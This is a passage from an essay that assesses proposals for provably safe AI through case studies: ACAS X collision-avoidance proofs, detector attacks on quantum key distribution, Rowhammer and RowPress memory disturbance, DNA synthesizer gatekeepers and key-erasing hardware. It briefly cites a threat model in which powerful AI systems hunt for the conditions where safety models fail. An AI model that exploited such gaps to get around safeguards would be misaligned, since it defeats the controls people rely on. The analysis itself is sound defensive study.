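- Nobody can predict the car's questions, or the lists without the secret.
- Only the key holds the secret. If the owner gives a copy to an accomplice, the car measures the distance to the accomplice.
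- The car allows no time for the key to compute its answer. Every 10 nanoseconds of allowance adds 1.5 metres to the limit, because the key might answer faster than expected.

The method also gives only an upper bound on distance. A device can always delay its reply and appear farther away than it is, so timing can prove that a key is near but not that an intruder has left.

### A proof about aircraft

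For most machines, no single law gives a useful limit, so engineers have to model how the machine moves. A team at Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University did this for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS X is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. When another aircraft comes too close, the system advises the pilot to keep or change vertical speed, for example to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more.

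ACAS X picks its advice from a table of scores, which its designers computed by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, and a direct proof would have to consider at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021). *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore first works out, without the table, the positions and speeds from which a given piece of advice is safe, and then compares the table's advice with the result.

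Their basic model has three equations. The horizontal distance *r* shrinks at a constant closing speed *r*ᵥ, the intruder's relative height *h* changes with the pilot's vertical speed *v*, and *v* changes with her acceleration *a*:

d*r*/d*t* = −*r*ᵥ, d*h*/d*t* = −*v*, d*v*/d*t* = *a*

The pilot may choose any acceleration that complies with the advice. After an order to climb, this means at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until she reaches the advised speed. Infinitely many flight paths comply, but the one with the least allowed acceleration lies below all the others. An intruder that stays more than 100 feet below this path whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally is safe from all of them, so the proof can use this bound without predicting what the pilot will do.

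Suppose two aircraft at the same height approach head-on at 1,000 feet a second. One pilot is flying level when she is told to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. At the minimum allowed acceleration, she takes about 3.1 seconds to reach that climb rate and 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The advice is safe if the aircraft are more than about 6,050 feet apart, roughly one nautical mile. If she flies level for five seconds before reacting, they must be more than about 11,050 feet apart.

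Jeannin and colleagues proved that no near collision can happen in the model, however long the flight lasts, if every piece of advice meets the condition for its safe region. They checked the proof in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. They also proved theorems for delayed reactions and for advice that the system can still correct later, and showed that, under the same assumptions, every three-dimensional encounter reduces to the two-dimensional model. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and automatically derives a formula for the safe region that can be checked directly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transfers the safety proof from one form of the safe-region condition to another with little extra work.

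The comparison with the table took about eight days on a cluster of ten machines and covered all 648 billion stored situations, with 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. Jeannin and colleagues counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the proved condition but other available advice would have met it. When they required the first advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, they found about 15 billion counterexamples among roughly 196 billion situations. When they allowed a later correction, they found between 32 million and 899 million among the 648 billion, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. In more than 10 billion further situations, no available advice met the condition.

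Many of these situations are harmless, because the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and ACAS X is designed to often delay its advice to avoid disturbing the pilot. But some revealed real faults. In one case the intruder was 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet a minute, while the pilot was climbing at 1,980 feet a minute. If both had continued, the pilot would have passed several hundred feet above the intruder. The table's advice was not to climb, which would have brought the two aircraft within 100 feet of each other vertically unless later advice corrected it. The ACAS X developers had independently found the same fault by simulation and were already fixing it. This suggests that the proof and the tests applied to the same system, though here the proof revealed nothing the tests had missed.

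Jeannin and colleagues proved the safe regions correct, but they did not prove that ACAS X is safe, and they call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. They checked only the situations stored in the table, whereas the real system interpolates between them. They also assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, which no sensor provides.

Their model also assumes that both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course and that the intruder never changes its vertical speed. Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed these assumptions by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved that however the intruder manoeuvres within set limits, the other pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a near collision. This result covers far more encounters, but it shows only that a safe manoeuvre exists, whereas the 2016 theorem guarantees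 safety however the pilot complies with the advice. The game-based proof also requires the pilot's aircraft to be able to overcome the intruder's worst manoeuvres, since nobody can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

These proofs use almost no physics beyond the relation between position, speed and acceleration. Whether advice is safe in practice depends mostly on numbers about people and aircraft: the pilot responds within five seconds, or three for an order to climb or descend more steeply, and accelerates by at least a quarter or a third of gravity. These values come from earlier research on collision avoidance, and Jeannin and colleagues kept them as symbols so that others can insert better ones. But no value covers a pilot who does the opposite of what the system advises. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, ACAS X's predecessor told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb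 while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller and collided with a cargo jet whose crew was descending on the system's advice, and 71 people died.

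## Attacks through physics that the proof left out

The proofs about ACAS X allow for a hostile pilot in the other aircraft, but not for someone who tampers with the sensors or the computer. Such an adversary acts at a level the model leaves out. Attacks of this kind have a long record in quantum key distribution, whose security proofs start directly from quantum mechanics, and in computer memory, whose designers try to hide its physics from software completely.

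### Secret keys from quantum mechanics

Quantum key distribution (QKD) gives two people, by convention Alice and Bob, a shared string of secret random bits with which they can encrypt messages. In the protocol that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, Alice sends single photons, each carrying one random bit in its polarisation. For each photon she randomly picks one of two codes, called *bases*. In one basis, horizontal means 0 and vertical means 1, while the other uses the two diagonal directions. Bob also picks a basis at random to measure each photon. If he picks the same one as Alice, he reads her bit, and if not, quantum mechanics makes his result random. Afterwards they announce their bases, but not their bits, and keep only the bits from photons for which the bases match.

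An eavesdropper, Eve, cannot copy a photon in an unknown state, and she doesn't know which basis Alice used while the photon is in flight. If she measures every photon and sends Bob a replacement, she uses the wrong basis half the time, and half of those replacements give Bob the wrong bit. Alice and Bob then disagree on a quarter of the bits they keep, which they notice when they compare a sample.

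A security proof has to cover every attack that quantum mechanics permits. It relies on a trade-off: the more Eve learns about bits sent in one basis, the more errors she causes in the other. If a fraction *e* of the kept bits is wrong in both bases, Alice and Bob can extract about

*r* = 1 − 2*h*(*e*), with *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

secret bits from each kept photon. They give up one *h*(*e*) to correct Bob's errors and the other to remove whatever Eve may know. With 2 per cent errors they keep 0.72 bits per photon. At 11 per cent nothing is left, and they abandon the key.

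This comes close to a guarantee by exclusion, since a general law limits Eve whatever equipment she owns. But the theorem also relies on assumptions about Alice's and Bob's equipment, for example that Alice's source emits one photon at a time and that Bob's detectors respond to photons as modeled.

### Detectors that did not behave as modelled

The assumption about the source failed first. Practical lasers sometimes emit two identical photons, and Eve could in principle keep one without causing any error. Cryptographers fixed this within the theory by changing the protocol and producing a new proof that covers such lasers. In the new protocol, Alice randomly varies the brightness of her pulses, so that tampering with the multi-photon pulses shows up in the statistics.

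The detectors were a more serious problem. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, examined a commercial system from each of ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies. Both used avalanche photodiodes, which respond to single photons only while the voltage across them is high enough. Under strong light the voltage dropped, and the photodiodes became ordinary light meters that registered only pulses above a certain brightness. Someone with access to the fibre could then control what Bob's equipment recorded.

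In the proof, measuring in the wrong basis gives random results, which produce the errors that reveal Eve. The manipulated detectors gave no result in such cases. Alice and Bob would have noticed only missing photons, which are normal in a long fibre. Lydersen and colleagues concluded that Eve could obtain a perfect copy of the key without leaving a trace. They showed full control of the detectors but did not build a complete eavesdropping device for the two products, because others had already tested such a device on a 290-metre experimental link.

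Quantum mechanics held throughout, but the device did not match the model, and this was hard to fix. A resistor in the power supply caused the voltage to drop. In the ID Quantique system, removing the resistor would not have been enough, because stronger light also heated the photodiode, with the same effect. A proof that ruled out only the electrical attack would have missed the thermal one. Lydersen and colleagues suggested placing a power meter at the entrance to Bob's equipment, but added that the security proof would have to include its readings and that the light needed to control a detector might be too weak for the meter to detect. ID Quantique introduced countermeasures after the researchers reported the flaw, and MagiQ said it had discontinued its system.

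In 2012 Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi published a more thorough fix. Alice and Bob both send photons to a station between them, which measures the photons together and announces the results. The proof allows for Eve controlling the station, so it holds however the detectors behave. This rules out all detector attacks, including those nobody has thought of, but Alice and Bob must still trust their light sources.

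### Replacing trust in the equipment with a test

*Device-independent* QKD also removes the assumptions about sources. Ishihara, Brendan and colleagues (2025) define it in *Long-distance device-independent quantum key distribution with standard optics tools* as making no assumptions about how the devices work inside. Instead, Alice and Bob test their devices statistically, using a test based on a theorem by the physicist John Bell.

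In each round of the test, Alice and Bob choose a setting, 0 or 1, for their devices, and each device answers +1 or −1. Let *E*(*x*, *y*) be the average product of the two answers when Alice's setting is *x* and Bob's is *y*. The test score is

*S* = *E*(0,0) + *E*(0,1) + *E*(1,0) − *E*(1,1)

Suppose the devices only read out answers that somebody prepared in advance, *a*₀ and *a*₁ for Alice's two settings and *b*₀ and *b*₁ for Bob's. Each round then contributes *a*₀(*b*₀ + *b*₁) + *a*₁(*b*₀ − *b*₁). One bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so *S* cannot exceed 2. With entangled particles, *S* can reach 2√2, about 2.83. A value of *S* above 2 therefore shows that Eve does not have a complete list of the answers, even if she built the devices.

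The score also limits how much she can know. If *Q* is the share of wrong bits in the rounds that Alice and Bob use for the key, then over a very long run each of those rounds yields at least

*r* = 1 − *h*(*Q*) − *h*(½ + ½√(*S*²/4 − 1))

secret bits. At *S* = 2 the last term is 1 and no key remains, while at 2√2 the term is zero.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, entangled two rubidium atoms through 11 kilometres of fibre and measured *S* = 2.612 and *Q* = 2.85 per cent. With these values, the formula gives 0.41 bits per key round. They used about 64 per cent of rounds for the key, so the average over all rounds is about 0.26 bits, close to the 0.275 they calculate for an endless run. Their actual run had 1.2 million rounds and took 624 hours. After allowing for statistical fluctuations, they estimate 0.112 bits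 per round, with a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 that the security claim fails. That is 0.06 bits a second, so generating a 256-bit encryption key takes more than an hour.

| Experiment | Fibre length | Secret key | Equipment the proof trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional QKD, 2023 | 10 km | 116 million bits per second | Light source and detectors |
| QKD with an untrusted middle station, 2023 | 1,002 km | About one bit per 10¹¹ light pulses, in the limit of a long run | Light sources |
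| Device-independent, trapped ions, 2022 | 3.5 m | About 3 bits per second | Neither |
| Device-independent, single atoms, 2026 | 11 km | 0.06 bits per second | Neither |
| Device-independent, single atoms, 2026 | 100 km | Above zero, in the limit of a long run | Neither |

At about 10 kilometres, distributing a key without trusting the equipment is therefore about two billion times slower. One reason is that Alice and Bob can no longer ignore missing results, since a hostile device could drop results selectively, much as the manipulated detectors did in 2010. Versions that use only photons therefore need very efficient detectors. *Long-range photonic device-independent quantum key distribution using SPDC sources and linear optics* (2025) puts the required efficiency at about 90 per cent for a useful key rate.

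Even the device-independent proof keeps several assumptions:

- Quantum mechanics correctly limits what Eve can know.
- Nobody can predict the settings, and the devices cannot influence them.
- The two devices do not communicate during a measurement.
- No unwanted signal carries results or settings out of the laboratories.
- The computers that process the results and store the key are trustworthy.
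- Alice and Bob can verify that public messages really come from each other, for which they need a short shared secret or conventional cryptography to begin with.
- If they use the devices again, the devices do not reveal an earlier key through later public messages.

The Bell test cannot detect a leak, because a device can answer unpredictably, pass the test, and then transmit its answers to Eve. Lu and colleagues had to prevent leaks with ordinary engineering. Light from their atoms and control lasers could have revealed results and settings, so they added filters that let through less than one part in ten million of that light. The filters block only particular wavelengths, so they don't fully secure the assumption that no signal of any kind leaks. All three stations were also in one laboratory, with the fibre wound on spools, and were too close together for the speed of light to rule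 out communication between the devices.

### What government agencies advise

The US National Security Agency does not recommend QKD for national security systems unless its limitations are overcome. It objects that QKD does not verify who sent a message, needs special equipment, often depends on trusted relay stations, and is easy to interrupt. It also argues that a real system's security comes from its hardware and engineering, not from the laws of physics. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre declined in 2020 to endorse QKD for government or military use. In January 2024, security agencies from France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden jointly concluded that QKD was suitable only for niche purposes.

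The agencies recommend prioritising *post-quantum cryptography*, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that experts believe even quantum computers cannot solve quickly, though nobody has proved this. They thus prefer familiar equipment that depends on an unproved mathematical assumption to equipment that has a proof from physics but is harder to check. Not every government agrees. China opened a QKD line of about 2,000 kilometres between Beijing and Shanghai in 2017, and the European Union is building its own network.

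Lydersen and colleagues compared their attack on QKD to attacks on faulty implementations of RSA, a widely used encryption method. Those attacks made RSA systems safer over time, so the researchers did not see their own as a reason to give up on QKD. The record partly supports them, since cryptographers have repeatedly changed the protocol or the theorem to cover a failed assumption. But before each repair, the equipment was open to attack even though the proof was correct.

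### Memory rows that disturb their neighbours

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. To read or write a row, the memory controller *opens* it by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it, then closes it by lowering the voltage. Because charge leaks away, the controller also *refreshes* every row, restoring its charge, at least once every 64 milliseconds.

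Programs and proofs about them assume that reading memory changes nothing and that writing changes only the chosen address. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that repeatedly opening one row of memory can flip bits in nearby rows, which violates both assumptions. They found this effect, now known as *Rowhammer*, in 110 of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the worst module, about one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable. In some modules, 139,000 openings were enough to flip a bit. At about 50 nanoseconds each, that many openings take 7 milliseconds, well within the 64 milliseconds between refreshes. A program without special privileges could cause errors, possibly in memory belonging to other programs.

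Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells can disturb each other, and they screened their products for it, but the vulnerable modules passed those tests. Kim and colleagues proposed three possible physical causes, including interference between neighbouring wires, but said they could not establish the cause without analysing the chips at the level of individual devices.

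They proposed a defence that did not depend on the cause. Each time a row opens, the memory refreshes its neighbours with a small probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the chance that a neighbour goes through 139,000 openings without a refresh is

0.999¹³⁹'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶¹

Other defences count how many times each row is opened. *PVAC* (2026) explains that if a row's neighbours are safe as long as it has been opened fewer than *N* times since their last refresh, it is enough to refresh them before the count reaches *N*. A short induction like the one for the water tank proves that the count stays below *N*, whatever program is running. Applying that proof to the physical chip requires the assumption that the neighbours are safe below *N*.

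### What the counters did not count

The 2014 experiments included a control program that repeatedly read from one open row. It caused no errors, and Kim and colleagues concluded that the errors come from opening and closing a row, not from reading it. The observation was correct for their module. Defences based on counting went further and assumed that only the number of openings mattered.

*RowPress* (Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues, 2023) showed that bit flips also depend on how long a row stays open. In tests of 164 chips from the three major manufacturers, the most effective pattern needed 17.6 times fewer openings than Rowhammer, on average, when each opening lasted 7.8 microseconds. At 70.2 microseconds, the longest the DDR4 memory standard allows, it needed 159 times fewer. In an extreme laboratory case, a single 30-millisecond opening flipped a bit.

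RowPress seems to work through a different physical mechanism from Rowhammer. Fewer than 0.013 per cent of the cells vulnerable to RowPress were also vulnerable to Rowhammer, so a manufacturer who replaced every cell that failed a Rowhammer test would have left almost all the cells vulnerable to RowPress in place. On a computer with built-in Rowhammer protection, an ordinary program caused errors through RowPress where conventional hammering caused none. Micron had described a similar effect in two earlier patents, so the industry already had some knowledge that the published defences left out.

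The random defence's guarantee depends on how many openings an attack needs. If that number falls by a factor of 159 for a chip, from 139,000 to about 870, the chance that a neighbour goes without a refresh rises from 4 × 10⁻⁶¹ to 42 per cent. The proof's reasoning is still valid, but it assumes the wrong number of openings.

Yağlıkçı and colleagues repaired the defences by limiting how long a row may stay open and lowering *N* to the value that applies at that limit. Adding this repair to one existing defence slowed programs by 3.6 per cent on average, and adding it to another did not slow them at all. The repair is good because the controller enforces the limit, so the attacker cannot exceed it. But it still relies on measured values of *N* and on the assumption that the list of relevant conditions is now complete.

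### Findings and standards since 2024

In April 2024 the standards body JEDEC added per-row activation counting (PRAC) to DDR5, the successor to DDR4. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), each row has a counter that goes up by one each time the row opens. When a counter reaches a set limit, the memory raises an alert and the controller must pause so the memory can refresh the rows at risk. This replaces guesses about which rows to watch with an exact count.

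However, PRAC is optional, and *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) reports a comparison in which it slowed programs by 8.4 per cent on average, even when nobody was attacking. DDR5 modules without it may stay in use for another decade. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google reported successful Rowhammer attacks on all 15 SK Hynix DDR5 modules they tested.

Other work has found that *N* varies from one measurement to the next. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) reports 1,000 successive measurements of individual rows. The number of openings needed varied in every row, and in one it ranged from 3,242 to 11,498. Despite extensive testing, the researchers found nothing that reliably predicts the minimum. Suppose an engineer takes the lowest of 1,000 measurements as her *N*. As with the steel bars, she can be 95 per cent confident that the number needed falls below this value in at most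 0.3 per cent of cases. But an attacker can try again after every refresh. If each attempt is a new draw, a 0.3 per cent chance gives him a success about every 21 seconds.

Disturbance can also reach distant rows, contrary to the claim that only nearby rows suffer. In *ColumnDisturb*, Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) tested 220 chips and found that opening a row, or keeping it open, can disturb cells through the wires that run along the columns. This can affect up to 3,072 rows, while existing defences refresh only a few neighbours. So far the danger is small, because only one module had errors within the normal refresh period, but the effect is stronger in newer chips with smaller cells. Refreshing all rows often enough to prevent it would reduce the throughput of memory-intensive systems by 42 per cent, so Yüksel and colleagues propose refreshing only the rows at risk. They do not yet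 know exactly what happens inside the cells. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) reports that RowPress is spreading too, with every row vulnerable in newer chips, compared with about 60 per cent in older chips from the same manufacturer.

Formal methods have started to help with the counters. Qu and Saileshwar (2026), in *AutoPRAC*, describe PRAC designs as finite machines and use a program to search for any sequence of events that defeats them. They found a previously unknown flaw in MOAT, a leading design, that human-designed attack patterns had not revealed. MOAT resets its counters in a way that lets up to 34 openings above the limit go undetected. This is a serious error when *N* is below 100, and a month earlier *Loaded Dice* had listed MOAT among the secure designs that work at such values.

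The search assumes a worst-case attacker, but only within a model that measures danger by how many times rows are opened. That model cannot represent a row that stays open too long or a column that disturbs a distant row, so no search through it can find these attacks.

### What a formal model of the chip would need

Omohundro uses Rowhammer as his main example of an attack on the layer below the one engineers have modelled. He says chip designers normally do fairly well at separating the digital circuit from its physical layout, and the layout from the electrical behaviour of the materials. But he thinks attackers are outpacing the defences against Rowhammer. Ideally, he says, manufacturers would build chips that provably match their digital model. For the many vulnerable chips already in use, he proposes a formal electrodynamic model of the effect and a provable description of every memory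 access pattern that causes errors. AI would then rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns. He doubts that any other technique could work.

Recent research illustrates how hard the first step is. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025) compared published models of the cell's physics with measurements on real chips and found that the models and measurements disagreed on basic points. When an attacker hammers the rows on both sides of a victim row, the leading model predicted that nearly all bit flips would be from 1 to 0, whereas real chips show flips in both directions.

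*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) traces the contradiction to *charge traps*, tiny defects that capture electrons and release them later. In its simulations, a trap near one of the two neighbouring wires makes flips from 1 to 0 easier and suppresses flips from 0 to 1, while a trap near the other wire does the reverse. Measurements support this, since only 1.5 to 7 per cent of the vulnerable cells flipped in both directions. To match the real chips, the simulations also had to include the correct distances between the wires and the cell, the density of another kind of trap deeper in the silicon, and the electrical interference between wires.

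These simulations explain results that the researchers already knew, and they are a real advance. A model that could support a proof would need much more:

- **The defects in every cell.** A 16-gigabit chip has about 17 billion cells, and nobody can map the traps in each one. The model would need a worst case that the manufacturer guarantees no cell exceeds.
- **The physical layout.** Manufacturers do not publish which addresses lie next to each other, so researchers have to work this out by experiment.
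- **The operating conditions.** Temperature, the stored data, and how long each row stays open and closed all affect the result.
- **Changes over time.** The researchers behind *Variable Read Disturbance* knew of no study that explains the variation in *N* at the level of the device.
- **Every route of disturbance.** A model that covers only neighbouring rows would prove a chip safe that fails through its columns.
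- **A proven limit on its own error.** In the simulated cell, a bit counts as flipped when the voltage changes by 0.1 volts, or about 6,200 electrons. If such a cell failed after 3,242 openings, it would gain or lose only about two electrons per opening. The error in the calculated leakage would have to be smaller still.

Electrodynamics alone covers little of this. The simulations also use models of how electrons move, tunnel and recombine in silicon, and the researchers calibrated these models against a manufacturer's measurements. The chip therefore raises the same problem as melting ice, except that the relevant defects differ from cell to cell.

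The model need not be exact, though, because a proof needs only a value of *N* that is certainly low enough. A generous margin could make up for much ignorance about the traps, but it would mean more frequent refreshing and a slower computer.

The plan to rewrite programs would require the computer to refuse all code that lacks a proof, because an attacker will not submit his program for rewriting. Two programs that are each harmless could also exceed the limit together if they use the same memory chip. A defence in the memory controller avoids both problems because it applies to whatever runs. *From Fleet to Lab* proposes such designs for existing DDR5 modules, which suggests that Omohundro is too pessimistic about other techniques. But those designs also need a value for *N*, and the physical model he demands is the only proposal here that would provide a basis for it.

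### Errors that an adversary can choose

Omohundro's example of a sabotaged steel beam shows why a model's good record in ordinary use offers little protection against attack. The formulas for bending depend on the steel's stiffness, which heat treatment hardly changes, but heat treatment strongly affects brittleness. A saboteur at the steelworks could therefore supply beams that bend exactly as the model predicts until they snap, and any number of further bending measurements would only confirm the model.

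The mathematics of the two situations differs. Let ε(*z*) be the error of a model under conditions *z*, and let *p*(*z*) be how often those conditions occur in ordinary use. Testing in ordinary use estimates the average error,

Σ *p*(*z*) ε(*z*)

while a proof against an adversary needs the largest error,

max ε(*z*), over all conditions *z* that the adversary can bring about.

Suppose a model fails completely under conditions that occur once in a billion uses and is perfect otherwise. Its average error is one in a billion, but its largest error is total. People rarely shine bright light into a QKD receiver by accident, and ordinary programs rarely open the same memory row 100,000 times between refreshes, so both devices would have done very well in tests under normal conditions.

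An adversary also removes the independence between failures that engineers rely on when they add spare parts. If two beams each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hidden flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 100 million. If a saboteur supplied both beams, both are almost certainly flawed.

The random refreshes that Kim and colleagues proposed still work against any attacker who cannot predict or change the memory's random numbers. If an attacker can influence a quantity only within known limits, the proof can use the worst value in that range, as it does for the time a DDR4 row stays open. Neither method helps with a quantity that the model leaves out.

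Omohundro therefore wants formal models to include the ways an adversary could break the assumptions of the level above. The beam model would then include the steelworks, with its furnaces, suppliers and inspections. This is sound advice, but someone has to think of those ways first. Specialists studied the same kind of chip throughout, yet nine years passed between the papers on Rowhammer and RowPress, and the column effect followed two years later.

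How much the omitted physics matters depends on the opponent. Omohundro says that weak models often suffice against a typical human, but he expects powerful AI systems to search for the conditions under which a model fails. Designers can respond by improving the model or by restricting the conditions an adversary can create. Examples of such restrictions are locking a steelworks, limiting how long a memory row stays open, and using hardware that erases its keys when someone opens the case.

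## Devices designed so that a physical proof is possible

An engineer who cannot prove that her tank is safe can build a different tank. Suppose she cuts a round hole 7 centimetres wide in the wall, with its centre 5 centimetres below the rim, where the volume would reach 100 litres. By the time the water gets that high, it leaves through the hole at about

√(2 × 9.81 × 0.05) ≈ 1 metre a second

The jet narrows as it leaves, which cuts the flow to about 60 per cent of what the hole's full area would give, so roughly 2.3 litres escape every second. The inlet delivers at most 2 litres a second, so the tank never overflows. This proof holds even if the valve, the sensor and the controller all fail, as long as the inlet stays within its limit and nobody blocks the hole.

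The proponents' second reply to their critics is that people can design systems simple enough to analyse. In a comment under Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro grants that reality is complicated and partly unknown, but says the task is to *design* systems in which people can have high confidence. He writes that every engineering discipline has ways of simplifying its problems until humans can solve them. A designer can leave out whatever she cannot analyse, which nobody can do with a city or a human body. The proponents apply this approach to DNA synthesizers, hardware that protects secrets, and a mechanical lock.

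### A DNA synthesizer with an approved list

A DNA synthesizer builds strands to order from four chemical bases, A, C, G and T. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a hypothetical plot in which terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus and hire a laboratory to make it. They want safeguards at every stage, including the synthesizer.

Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that DNA sequences are harmless to people, the task for which he allowed a thousand years. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* he says that about 40 per cent of human RNA is still unknown, and that nobody understands the role of some strands recently discovered in the gut. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had not proposed this. They assume a list of approved sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, and the proof has to show only that no AI can get the machine to make anything else.

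The papers support both readings. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety", which could mean a check against a list. But in the same sentence they write that AI for biochemical design would not synthesize anything unless it was "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues go further with an example in which the specification rejects every sequence that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accepts useful ones. An AI "bioengineering agent" verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. A fixed list can't do that, because the agent has to judge sequences that nobody has examined. Dickson quotes this example, so he and Hatfield-Dodds were criticising a claim that is in the papers. Omohundro, who co-wrote both papers, is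 defending a narrower claim.

The narrower proposal is also better, because its proof does not involve biology. A program that compares an order with a list is short and easy to verify. The remaining claims are about the machine: that only the controller can operate the valves, that the chemicals and plumbing match the design, and that the machine makes what the controller orders.

Even the last of these claims is false as it stands. A synthesizer adds one letter at a time, and each addition fails on a small share of the strands. If 99.5 per cent succeed, a strand of 200 letters, which takes 199 additions, comes out complete in

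0.995¹⁹⁹ ≈ 37 per cent

of cases. The rest have errors, so the machine always makes some molecules that are not on the list. The engineer has to write a specification that tolerates such faulty copies, and the board has to consider them when it approves a sequence. Laboratories also routinely join short strands into longer ones, so the board must think about what a sequence could become part of.

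A machine with an approved list can block hazardous sequences that current screening may miss. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), screening has often relied largely on similarity to known hazardous sequences. AI can now help to rewrite a known hazardous function as a sequence that looks quite different. The machine refuses the rewritten sequence because it is not on the list.

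It also refuses every other new strand. There are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible strands of 200 letters, and researchers mostly order ones that nobody has made before. Every order for a new strand would therefore go to the board, whose members would have to make the judgement the proof avoids. Hatfield-Dodds raised a similar problem in the comments under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, where he asked his opponents to specify a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on both gene editing and biosecurity. Nobody in the thread attempted it.

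The proof also covers only machines that have the gatekeeper. Omohundro says today's synthesizers let anybody make anything, and benchtop models are spreading. A government that wanted the guarantee would have to use law and inspection to replace or control the existing machines.

### Ammann's bound on viruses

Ammann thinks biology can supply more than a list. To guarantee that a virus does not infect people, she says, one can compare each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair can let the virus into the cell, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, she says the virus is harmless. Dickson had argued that predicting what a new virus does to a person requires simulating the whole body. Ammann replies that only precise predictions require this, such as how many times a patient will cough.

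This would be an enclosure in the sense used earlier. It would also exclude some useful things, such as gene therapies that have to enter cells, and Ammann accepts this. Human cell surfaces have about 3,000 kinds of protein, so checking a virus with 10 proteins would take about 30,000 comparisons, which is manageable.

But the check is not sound as she describes it. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so comparing proteins only with proteins can miss the first step of infection. HIV normally needs two different surface proteins, one after the other, so pairing a viral protein with just one of them would not show entry. A biologist can fix both omissions from textbooks, but it is hard to show that there are no others.

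Each comparison also needs a calculation with a proven error bound. At body temperature, an error of 3 kilocalories per mole in the binding energy changes the predicted binding strength by a factor of about 130. The method covers only viruses that infect people, not toxins or crop diseases.

Ammann also sketches a wider system, which she calls a "civilisational immune system". Laboratories would flag DNA fragments whose proteins bind to human cells, and would develop an antibody against each one in advance. Synthesizers would refuse to make the fragments for which no antibody can work, and a monitoring network would look for the others in the environment. She offers this as an illustration and says it is beyond current capabilities. The plan is sensible for public health, but the antibodies and monitoring are useful because the proof might not hold.

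### Hardware that erases its keys

A gatekeeper runs on a physical machine, and someone who can open the machine may be able to replace the gatekeeper's rules. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that the device store a secret cryptographic key that it needs in order to work or to identify itself to other devices. When its sensors detect tampering, the device erases the key (*zeroisation*) and becomes useless to the attacker. For laboratories, they suggest a physical equivalent that destroys dangerous chemicals or biological materials if someone breaks in.

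They list sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, and would like "proofs of detection of every physically possible attack". Such a proof must show that the device always erases the key before an attacker reaches it. Suppose a mesh of fine wires surrounds the memory 5 millimetres away, and the device needs a microsecond to notice a cut wire and erase the key. A tool that cuts the mesh would then have to travel faster than 5 kilometres per second to reach the memory before the key is erased.

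| What crosses the 5 millimetres | Speed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A drill | 1 centimetre a second | Half a second |
| The jet from a shaped explosive charge | 8 kilometres a second | 0.6 microseconds |
| Light | 300,000 kilometres a second | 17 trillionths of a second |

The device can easily erase its key before a drill reaches it, but an explosive is too fast. The only speed limit that physics sets for every attacker is the speed of light, and no circuit can erase the key quickly enough to beat an attack at that speed. The designer therefore has to limit the proof to a specified class of slower attackers, or prove that any attack fast enough to beat the circuit also destroys the key.

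Erasing data is a physical process too. Some memory chips keep their contents for a while after they lose power, and much longer when they are cold, so an attacker may chill the device before opening it. The designer can add a temperature sensor and treat unusual cold as an attack, but only if somebody already knows about this effect.

Manufacturers already sell hardware that erases its keys when someone tampers with it, and laboratories certify it by testing. The best-known standard is FIPS 140, which the United States and Canada use for cryptographic modules. At Level 2, the case must show visible signs if someone has opened it. At Level 3, the module must erase its secrets when someone opens a cover. At Level 4, it must detect penetration from any direction and withstand or respond to abnormal voltages and temperatures. Accredited laboratories study the design and try to defeat sample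 modules, so a certificate means that competent people tried certain methods and failed. The 2001 version of the standard also required a formal model at Level 4, but the model described the module's security rules, not the physics of its case.

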